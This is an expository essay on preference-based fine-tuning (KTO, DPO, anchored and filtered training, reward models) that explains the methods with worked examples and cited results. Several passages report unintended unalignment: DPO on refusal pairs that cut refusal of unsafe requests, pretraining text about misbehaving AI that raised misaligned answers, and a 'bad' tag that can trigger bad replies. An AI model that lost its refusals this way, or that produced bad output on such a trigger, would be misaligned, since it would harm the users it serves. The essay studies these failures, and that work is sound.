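A label's effect also weakens when the reply's probability has moved far in the wrong direction. For example, if a good reply has become much less likely, KTO does little to raise its probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when the label is wrong, but it can also mean the model learns too little from correct examples that are hard to learn.

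The reference point, z₀, discourages changes that make a good reply more likely by moving all the model's replies away from the base policy. Such changes also raise z₀, so the loss hardly improves. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch. Removing z₀ lowered scores by 3.6 points on the reasoning tasks and 4.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

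"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends setting the multipliers for good replies (λ_D) and bad replies (λ_U) so that λ_D × (number of good replies) is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U × (number of bad replies). With one good reply for every ten bad ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. In one test, training with 90% of the good replies discarded and the multipliers adjusted still gave better results than DPO with the full data.

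Whether KTO outperforms DPO depends on the task and the data. On GSM8K, Ethayarajh and colleagues report 53.5% for KTO and 40.0% for DPO, and KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one reply from each pair. But *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's human preference data. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the preferences are consistent and contain little noise, and KTO to do better when annotators contradict one another.

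Ethayarajh and colleagues also consider annotators who disagree. Suppose a share p prefers reply a and the rest prefer b. Under DPO's best solution, the odds of a against b are the base policy's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With p at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. If the base policy made b 100 times as likely as a, the model would still favour b, the minority's choice. They prove that a KTO update moves the model towards the majority's choice when good and bad labels have equal weight. DPO also moves the model that way, but it can stop before the majority's choice becomes the more likely one.

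### Thumbs as a classification problem

Binary classifier optimisation uses the same kind of data as KTO. Jung and colleagues treat βr as the output of a classifier that should predict whether a reply got a thumbs-up. The loss is −log σ(βr − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − βr) for a thumbs-down, where δ is the midpoint between the two groups' average βr. As a bad reply becomes very unlikely, its loss and the push to make it even less likely both approach 0.

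Without the offset, the classifier loss summed over a chosen and a rejected reply is always larger than the DPO loss for the same pair, because (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) is always greater than 1 + e^(−(a+b)). In the earlier DPO example, where the correcting reply rose from 0.18 to 0.27 and the agreeing reply halved, the DPO loss was 0.64 and the classifier loss would be 1.33. Lowering the classifier loss far enough therefore forces the DPO loss down, even if nobody compared the two replies. A well-chosen offset δ narrows the gap, and adding it clearly improved results on both datasets that Jung and colleagues tried.

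The argument depends on thumbs-up and thumbs-down coming from the same prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code. Jung and colleagues correct for this by training a small classifier to estimate how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up set. They then multiply the loss for a thumbs-down by those odds. A thumbs-down on a coding prompt with a 20% chance of coming from the thumbs-up set gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, while one on a writing prompt with an 80% chance gets 4. They took their thumbs from helpfulness scores in an existing dataset rather than from user clicks, counting a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down.

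Binary classifier optimisation pushes hardest on replies whose probabilities have moved far in the wrong direction, whereas KTO ignores them. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a loss of this shape in KTO, the trained model scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K, so the better choice probably depends on how many of the labels are wrong.

### How a chosen reply can lose probability

DPO applies a plus-one and a minus-one together. Its update for one pair is

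Δθ = η β σ(βr_rejected − βr_chosen) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The σ factor starts at 0.5. It shrinks to 0.05 when βr_chosen is 3 above βr_rejected, and grows to 0.95 when βr_chosen is 3 below. The factor depends only on the gap between the two, which can widen in three ways. βr_chosen can rise while βr_rejected falls, both can rise with βr_chosen rising more, or both can fall with βr_rejected falling more.

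*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the probability of chosen replies. It couldn't happen in the three-reply example, because each logit there moves independently, so a plus-one on C with a minus-one on A always raises C's probability. In a language model, a token's logit is the inner product of two vectors, one representing the text so far and one belonging to the token. To favour "No" over "Never", training shifts the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which changes every token's logit.

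In an invented example, the first coordinate of each token's vector stands for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 2) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The direction of training is (−1, −1), so a step of size 1 changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities start at 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, they end at about 0.28, 0.005 and 0.71. The step raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from 8 to 59, as the label was meant to do, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

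Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while variants of "Yes" became more likely. Some displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" became more likely.

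They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies per request, and a judging model ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, and a reward model ranked the two. After training, the share of unsafe requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

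According to their analysis, the risk is greatest when the model represents the two replies in similar ways. They score this similarity by adding up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each reply, taking the inner product of the two sums and subtracting the squared length of the chosen reply's sum. When they trained models on groups of pairs with different scores, higher scores went with larger drops in the chosen replies' probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one reply into the other, didn't predict these drops. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an ordinary SFT term for the chosen reply, in effect an extra plus-one, also kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less.

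No annotator labelled the pairs that caused the drop. Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs that people had labelled, with replies from a varied set of models, and found no displacement. The variety of the replies may matter more than who labelled them. If a person chose between two polite refusals, the same formula would apply, with the same risk. Razin and colleagues add that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record.

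### Setting the direction for each reply

Sometimes a chosen reply should become less likely, because imitating a weaker model's reply could make a good model worse. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that about 80% of the chosen replies in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, came from models weaker than the one they were training.

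Anchored preference optimisation lets the developer specify the direction. One version, APO-zero, has the loss

−σ(βr_chosen) + σ(βr_rejected)

and pushes the chosen reply up and the rejected one down. The other, APO-down, has the loss

σ(βr_chosen) − σ(βr_chosen − βr_rejected)

and lowers both, the rejected one more. In all these terms the push fades once a probability has moved far from its starting point.

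D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes over each dataset and averaged the change in its score on a benchmark of hard questions across all passes. On UltraFeedback, whose replies were mostly weaker than the model's own, APO-down gained 0.6 points, DPO lost 0.7 and APO-zero lost 2.0. In another dataset, the chosen replies were GPT-4-turbo's light revisions of the model's own. There, APO-zero gained 2.9 points, DPO lost 1.7 and APO-down lost 5.2. The right direction to push the chosen replies' probability thus depended on whether those replies were better than the model's own, which a preference label doesn't show.

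The lightly revised pairs were the most useful of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' four datasets, which seems to conflict with the finding that similar pairs cause displacement. The results are compatible if similar pairs isolate the quality that matters but are risky under a loss that depends only on the gap. The two groups also measured similarity differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues counted shared tokens and edits, and Razin and colleagues found that edits predict displacement poorly.

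Another way to restrain DPO is to soften the label. DPO normally treats the chosen reply as better with probability 1, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite gap in scores. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the target according to how much better the chosen reply is. With a target of 0.6, training widens the gap if it is below log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and narrows it if it is above. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model using human votes for Reddit replies, ordinary DPO lowered the score on a chat benchmark scored from 1 to 10 from 6.84 to 6.49, while graded targets raised it to 7.23.

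### Training on only good or only bad replies

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of +1 and −1 separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions to each problem at every pass. An automatic checker gave each solution +1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it was not. One model learned only from the correct solutions and another only from the incorrect ones.

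| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Only plus-ones | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Only minus-ones | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with plus-ones at a tenth of their weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model trained only on incorrect solutions did slightly better than the one trained only on correct solutions, and its solutions stayed as varied as before. Plus-ones kept moving probability toward solutions the model had already found and away from other valid ones. On two smaller competition sets, the model trained only on plus-ones scored slightly higher with a single attempt but lower with many.

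Zhu and colleagues show that, as in the three-reply example, a minus-one raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Their loss uses the penalised token's probability π where the signed-weight formula uses its logarithm, so the push on that token's logit is π(1 − π), which shrinks to zero as the token becomes rare. The solutions are freshly sampled from the model, so it gets a minus-one only for mistakes it still makes.

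The redistribution doesn't depend on who assigned the mark, so it also happens with human labels, but the good results may not carry over. They require the model's next choices to be better than the penalised one. That is plausible for a model with strong mathematical training, but not in the Great Wall example, where the next choice is another false claim. An answer checker also makes few mistakes, whereas an annotator who believes a misconception will give minus-ones to correct replies. The checker can mark new solutions at every training step at almost no cost. Annotators can't work that fast, so developers use fixed collections of marks or a reward model trained on them.

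The best balance between plus-ones and minus-ones also differs between studies. Zhu and colleagues got good results by giving plus-ones a tenth of the weight of minus-ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues, working with a fixed dataset, found that halving the weight of plus-ones cut the score on the reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest giving minus-ones more weight only where avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

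Which bad replies get marked also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near-miss wrong answers than from random ones, and trains a separate model to write plausible mistakes. The three-reply example suggests one reason. A plain minus-one on C, the least likely reply, moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A, which the model already preferred, gains the probability that both B and C lose.

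### Using the mark as a tag

A developer can also avoid negative weights with conditional SFT, in which each training reply is tagged with its mark. Every weight is +1, so there is no penalty to limit. Korbak and colleagues tested this method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) and, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, found that it worked better than unlikelihood training.

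If the tagged replies are samples from the model itself and it learns the tags perfectly, the result follows from Bayes' rule:

π(y | good) = π(y) × P(good | y) / P(good)

Suppose annotators mark A as good 20% of the time, B 50% and C 80%, so that 35% of replies get the good tag. Given that tag, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.34, 0.43 and 0.23. The probability of C, the correcting reply, has more than doubled, but B is now the most likely answer because annotators accepted it half the time and the model already wrote it often. Repeated plus-ones on C would keep raising its probability, but repeating the same tagged examples does not.

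*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* lists a similar use of tags for reasoning, in which Wang and colleagues (2024) put a prefix on whole incorrect solutions. A model trained with tags can still write the bad replies, and anyone who can insert the "bad" tag can make it do so.

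## How the choice of examples acts as a label

Conditional SFT keeps bad replies in the training set and tags them. More often, developers remove the bad replies and run ordinary SFT on the rest. In the signed-weight formula, every kept example has a weight of +1 and every dropped one a weight of 0, so no example directly lowers a reply's probability. The filtering still shapes which replies the model tends to produce, because dropping some kinds of reply more often than others changes their proportions in the training data.

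### How a filter changes the proportions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate replies, of which 300 use bulleted lists and 700 are in prose. Reviewers keep 60% of the list replies and 40% of the prose ones. The kept set contains 180 list replies and 280 prose replies, so 39% of it is lists. A model that reproduces the kept set exactly will use lists in 39% of its replies instead of 30%, even though nobody marked a prose reply as bad.

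The calculation is the same as for the "good" tag in conditional SFT, but uses a reply's chance of being kept instead of its chance of being marked good. The result depends only on the ratio between these chances for lists and prose. Reviewers who kept 6% of list replies and 4% of prose replies would also end up with 39% lists, so a stricter filter doesn't necessarily teach a stronger preference.

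The reviewers may never have thought about lists. If they judged completeness, and the replies with lists happened to be more complete, the kept set would contain the same surplus of lists. The model would learn to write more complete replies and to use more lists.

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. If reviewers reject most replies to medical questions, few medical questions remain in the kept set. The model's answers to such questions will then depend mainly on what it learned from other subjects.

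### Filtered training as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show how this kind of training relates to maximising a reward. Give every reply that passes the filter a reward R of 1 and every other reply 0. The reinforcement-learning objective J is the average reward of the replies the model writes, which is the chance that a reply would pass. If the candidates came from a policy π₀, the objective is also an average over those candidates:

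J = average of R(y) × π(y)/π₀(y)

For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Putting the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) in place of x gives

J ≥ c × (average of log π(y) over the kept replies) + a constant

where c is the share of candidates that passed. The average on the right is what SFT on the kept replies maximises. Filtered SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the reward. The two sides are equal when π is the same as π₀, and the gap between them grows as training moves the model away from the policy that wrote the candidates.

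Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with a choice between two levers. The left one pays out half the time, and the right one always pays out. The original policy pulls each equally often, so the successful pulls include twice as many on the right as on the left. SFT on these successes trains the model to pull the right lever two thirds of the time. The following values come from applying the formulas to their example.

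| Probability of pulling right | Average reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original policy) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 (after filtered SFT) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.11 |

The reward keeps rising until the policy always pulls right, but the bound peaks when it pulls right two thirds of the time. Training stops there because the kept set still contains left pulls, and SFT heavily penalises a model for giving them a low probability.

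The bound also leaves out the failures. Suppose the kept set contains 100 right pulls and 50 left pulls. In Qin and Springenberg's example, these would come from 100 attempts on each lever, so the right lever is better. But the same kept set could come from 200 attempts on the right lever and 50 on the left, and SFT would then produce the same model even though the left lever is better.

Their remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies the weight of each kept example by q(y)/π₀(y), where q is usually a slightly older copy of the model in training. Dividing by π₀ restores information about how often the original policy tried each lever. In the two-lever example, right pulls gain weight as the model chooses them more often, until the model always pulls right. The weights can grow too large in larger problems, so Qin and Springenberg limit their size.

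They tried the method on a 32-billion-parameter model with 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems. The gain was 3.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 0.4 points on an easier mathematics test.

A developer may not always want to come closer to the true objective. In the list example, the policy with the highest reward writes only lists, because lists pass most often, at 60%. One round of filtered SFT raises the average pass rate only from 46% to 48%. If the reviewers favoured lists by accident, training on the loose bound limits how strongly the model picks up that preference.

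Examples with equal weights can also differ in how much they influence the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as a form of reinforcement learning in which the implied reward for a demonstration is 1/π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model assigns to it. The least likely examples therefore get the largest reward. Dynamic fine-tuning, an existing method, multiplies each example's loss by its current probability to cancel this effect. The drawback is that training then concentrates on examples that the model already assigns a high probability, which amounts to a second round of selection without human review.

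Dynamic fine-tuning on 10,000 medical questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average test score from 31.4 to 29.2, while ordinary SFT raised it to 33.4. Adding a KL penalty to dynamic fine-tuning brought the score to 42.0. On mathematics, with a different 7-billion-parameter model, dynamic fine-tuning outscored SFT even without the penalty, 27.8 to 16.7.

### Rejection sampling

Developers often draw the candidate examples from the model they are training. In rejection sampling, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and the developer filters them with a reward model or an automatic checker and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. The developer can then repeat the process with fresh samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as methods that follow this pattern. These methods are stable because they leave failed replies out of the loss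 instead of giving them a negative weight.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples is stable, but *Agent Q* (2024) reports that it tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since a reinforcement-learning run may learn from many more correct solutions than a fixed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set contains. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* found that SFT generalised much better when given as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning.

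### What happens when filtering repeats

Suppose the developer in the list example repeats the process, each time sampling new replies from the latest fine-tuned model. The reviewers' standards don't change, and in every round they keep 60% of the lists and 40% of the prose replies. Each round then multiplies the odds of a list by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The share of lists rises from 30% to 39%, then 49%, 59%, 68% and 76.5% after five rounds. After ten it is 96%.

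*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where people pick a favourite from several outputs. Image generators such as Midjourney produce four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures. Users chose the pictures for themselves, but their choices became labels for later models.

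In their analysis, a user picks one of K outputs, each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is that output's reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. When K is very large, retraining on the picks multiplies each output's probability by e^r and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds the factor is e^(tr), and the resulting distribution is the solution to the RLHF objective with β = 1/t. Five rounds of choosing and retraining therefore have the same effect as one RLHF run with β = 0.2, although nobody built a reward model or wrote down a reward.

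The effect is weaker when there are few replies to choose from, because choosing from K replies can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of K in one round. If lists have a reward of log 1.5 and prose has a reward of 0, choosing from two replies raises the share of lists from 30% to 34% in the first round, and choosing from four raises it to 37%. As the number of replies grows, the share approaches 39%, the same as in the filtering example.

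Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in each round of retraining by an amount at least proportional to its variance. Improvement is therefore fastest while the outputs still differ in reward. If retraining uses only curated output, the variance eventually falls to zero and the model produces only outputs with the highest reward it could reach at the start. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the beginning of this in an image model, which produced a growing share of aeroplanes, the most preferred of the ten classes in its training data.

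Mixing in uncurated data limits the drift toward lists but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose half of each round's training set comes from the original candidates, 30% of which are lists, and the other half is freshly filtered. The share of lists then settles at 40%. At that point, filtering raises the share to 50% in the filtered half, and averaging that with the 30% in the original half gives 40% again.

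Keeping old data isn't enough to preserve variety. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that when a training pool retains the original data and adds newly selected output every round, variety still shrinks towards zero if the selection favours outputs close to a narrow target. It shrinks more slowly than when each round replaces the pool. This is compatible with the result for mixed data, because the original examples become a shrinking share of a growing pool, while in the list example they always make up half. Qiao and colleagues mainly study hospitals and banks that can check synthetic data only against their own records, where the narrow target reflects missing data rather than anyone's taste.

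All these calculations hold the reviewers' preferences constant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead models users whose preferences change with the output they see. Someone who reads mostly lists might come to expect them, which would raise the pass rate for lists in later rounds. The paper also proposes steering where the process settles by choosing the reference data and its share of the mix, and tests this on image models and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

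### What a thousand examples can teach

Selection can have a large effect even when it happens only once. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or RL. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction. They wrote 200 themselves and adapted the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

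The Stack Exchange rules in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" show how much a filter can specify. The researchers took the top-voted answer to a question if its score was at least 10. They discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers written in the first person and answers that referred to other answers. They also removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code. The length rule would have given a correct two-sentence answer about the Great Wall a weight of 0. On Reddit, where the most popular replies are often jokes, they picked examples by hand.

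On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated the model's replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, once with the filters and once without. The version trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. ChatGPT gave the scores, so part of the gain could reflect a match between the style of the filtered answers and ChatGPT's own.

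Zhou et al. (2023), in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested it by training one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems.

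| | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o on the same problems | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Correct on questions needing several facts | 21% | 36% |
| Preferred by GPT-4o on the same questions | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judging model nearly always preferred the replies of the model that got most answers wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the replies' chatbot style. The original evidence for the hypothesis also came from preference comparisons, so it may have measured style more than ability.

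Their analysis of mistakes supports part of the hypothesis. When they trained on increasing numbers of task examples, most of the improvement in format came from the first 100. Reasoning errors kept falling as they added more, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. A small curated set can therefore determine how a model writes, but developers need more data to improve its reasoning.

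*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring, in bits, the length of the program needed to make a pre-trained model perform a task well. The tasks tested covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. This fits the idea that pre-training supplies most of what a model needs for those tasks.

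Recent evidence on faults such as social bias and invented facts also suggests that the amount of training data isn't the main factor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares 1,449 fine-tuning methods that automated research systems developed to correct such faults. For seven of the faults, the correlation between the size of the training set and the score was between −0.12 and +0.11. The methods also differed in their losses, filters and settings, so adding data to any one method might still help.

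### Filters on pre-training text

Developers also filter pre-training text, which has far too many pages for people to review. A blocklist drops every page that contains a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the blocklist for C4, an early collection of filtered web pages, disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups, including inoffensive pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The people who compiled the list wanted to exclude obscenity, but a word on its own doesn't show how the writer is using it.

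A quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles a set of reference texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of the filter described for GPT-3 to American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores didn't correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim. The choice of reference texts therefore acted as a judgement about writers, even though nobody had compared the newspapers.

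More recently, researchers have studied whether developers should remove harmful text at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before pre-training, then measured the models' knowledge of the subject, including after further training meant to restore it. The filtered models were much more resistant to that training than models with safeguards added afterwards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

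Li and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), added toxic text to the pre-training data of small models. The models wrote more toxic text at first. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote. After this adjustment, they balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained on cleaner text.

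The two results are compatible. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model lacks specialised knowledge when an attacker can retrain it, while Li and colleagues measured how a model behaves when its developer controls it and applies the correction. Such an attacker could also leave out that correction. A developer might reasonably remove instructions for making a pathogen from the training data but keep insults, since recognising insults helps a model avoid them.

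Text about AI can affect a model's behaviour in a similar way. Tice and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), pre-trained models on different amounts of text describing AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about misbehaving AI led to more misaligned answers, and more text about well-behaved AI led to fewer. Later fine-tuning reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Dropping or repeating such documents acts as a label on the model's own conduct, even though the documents contain no replies to imitate. However, filters can only act on what their designers know how to detect, and some traits pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

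### Tracing the lighthouse stories

Researchers can rarely trace a finished model's habit back to the examples its developers kept. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to do so for models' habit of writing similar stories. They sent five versions of the request "write a story" to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected 20,000 stories. Eleven words accounted for much of the similarity, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

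The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for a source. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in a collection of recent novels and 4.0 times in OLMo's pre-training fiction. The rate was higher in the stories used for fine-tuning and later training, at 52.7, but still far below the rate in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in this later data, or about 4%, contained any of the eleven words.

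| Training stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| RL | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words are more common in the stages that train on preferences or rewards, which is consistent with the preference stages favouring such stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen reply in each preference pair. If the rejected replies mentioned lighthouses just as often, the labels didn't favour lighthouses, and the higher share reflects only how the developers obtained the candidate replies.

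The overall share of 4% may also understate how common lighthouse stories were among the training answers to open requests. Much of the training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, and some is adult. The lighthouse stories are concentrated in topics with generic fiction, which is probably closer to what a model should write when a user asks only for "a story".

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving the safest stories as the default. If so, the lighthouse keeper became more likely because other stories became less likely, much as the second false claim did in the Great Wall example. They leave this explanation to future work. Researchers could test it directly by retraining OLMo 3 once without the 3,053 stories and once without the training that discourages unsafe content, then checking which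 change removes Elias from the model's stories.

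## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

To filter far more replies than reviewers have time to read, or to score the new replies a model writes during RL, developers train a reward model on preference pairs. They usually start from a pre-trained language model, whose last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. They replace that layer with one that produces a single number for the whole reply, then adjust the network until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones.

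### Deriving the loss

The loss follows from an assumption about how people choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from the Luce choice rule. It assumes that each reply y has a positive weight s(y) for the annotator, who chooses reply A over reply B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A reply with a weight of 3 therefore beats one with a weight of 2 in 60% of comparisons. Any positive weight can take the form e^r for some number r. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

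P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and r is the score that the network has to learn. The best scores are those that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss to minimise, and for one pair it is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose 100 annotators see the Great Wall pair, and 60 choose the reply that agrees with the user while 40 choose the correction. If d is the score of the agreeing reply minus that of the correction, the average loss is

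−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, where the gap d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.673 at 0.41 and 0.927 at 2, so training corrects gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow.

The gap between two scores reflects how often annotators chose one reply over the other, not how much better it is. A 60–40 split produces a gap of 0.41 whether the annotators disagreed over a trivial choice of words or dangerous medical advice. In the Great Wall pair, the false reply gets the higher score, and later training can increase the effect of that small advantage.

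Most datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss on a single pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the two scores becomes. The network learns a gap near 0.41 because it uses the same parameters for many similar pairs, and about 60% of their labels favour the same kind of response. A network that trains too long on a small dataset can memorise individual labels instead.

Dumoulin and colleagues prove that, if annotators follow the Luce rule and any two replies can appear together in a comparison, the best possible score for a reply is the logarithm of the weight the annotator gives it, plus a constant. They tested this with a simulated annotator that made 32,768 comparisons of numbers between −10 and 10, and a small network closely recovered the annotator's preferences. The result depends on the Luce rule, under which score gaps add. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats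 C 60% of the time, the gaps add up to 0.81, so A must beat C 69% of the time. Real annotators may not be this consistent, especially when they differ from one another.

### Why the better of two bad replies still wins

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both has no effect. Suppose both replies to the Great Wall prompt are false, and 80% of annotators choose the more polite one. The loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The scores could be 5 and 3.61, or −5 and −6.39. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good, as *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* points out. RL still works with such scores, because adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

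Ranking the two false replies is harmless if other pairs connect them to a correct one. If a correction beats the polite false reply 70–30, it scores 0.85 higher, which places all three replies on one scale. Without such pairs, the correction's score depends on what the network has learned from other prompts.

Developers can let annotators reject both replies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when picking a winner would be pointless. They excluded these comparisons from training, which avoids treating a bad reply as the winner but also discards the information that both were bad. Marking each reply −1 would keep that information.

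### What one bit per pair hides

An annotator may weigh accuracy, safety, politeness and clarity before choosing a reply. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes how the dataset reduces these considerations to a single signal. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information and doesn't include the reason. The reward model can therefore learn to score replies on any feature that differs between the chosen and rejected replies, even if that feature wasn't the reason for the choice.

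A reward model with only two features shows how this happens. Let the score be

r = w₁ × (correctness) + w₂ × (use of a list)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. After each pair, training changes the weights by

Δw = η (1 − σ(gap)) × (features of chosen reply − features of rejected reply)

Suppose every pair contrasts a correct list with a false paragraph, and annotators choose the correct list 80% of the time. The correct list should then score 1.39 higher than the false paragraph. The weights for correctness and list format both start at zero and change by the same amount at each training step, so each ends at 0.69. The model would then give a false list and a correct paragraph the same score, even if every annotator cared only about correctness.

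The tie breaks if the network represents one feature more strongly. If a list has the value 2 instead of 1, lists get four fifths of the credit, and the false list scores 0.83 above the correct paragraph. To fix this, the developer needs pairs in which the correct answer isn't the one with the list, because more pairs of the same kind won't help.

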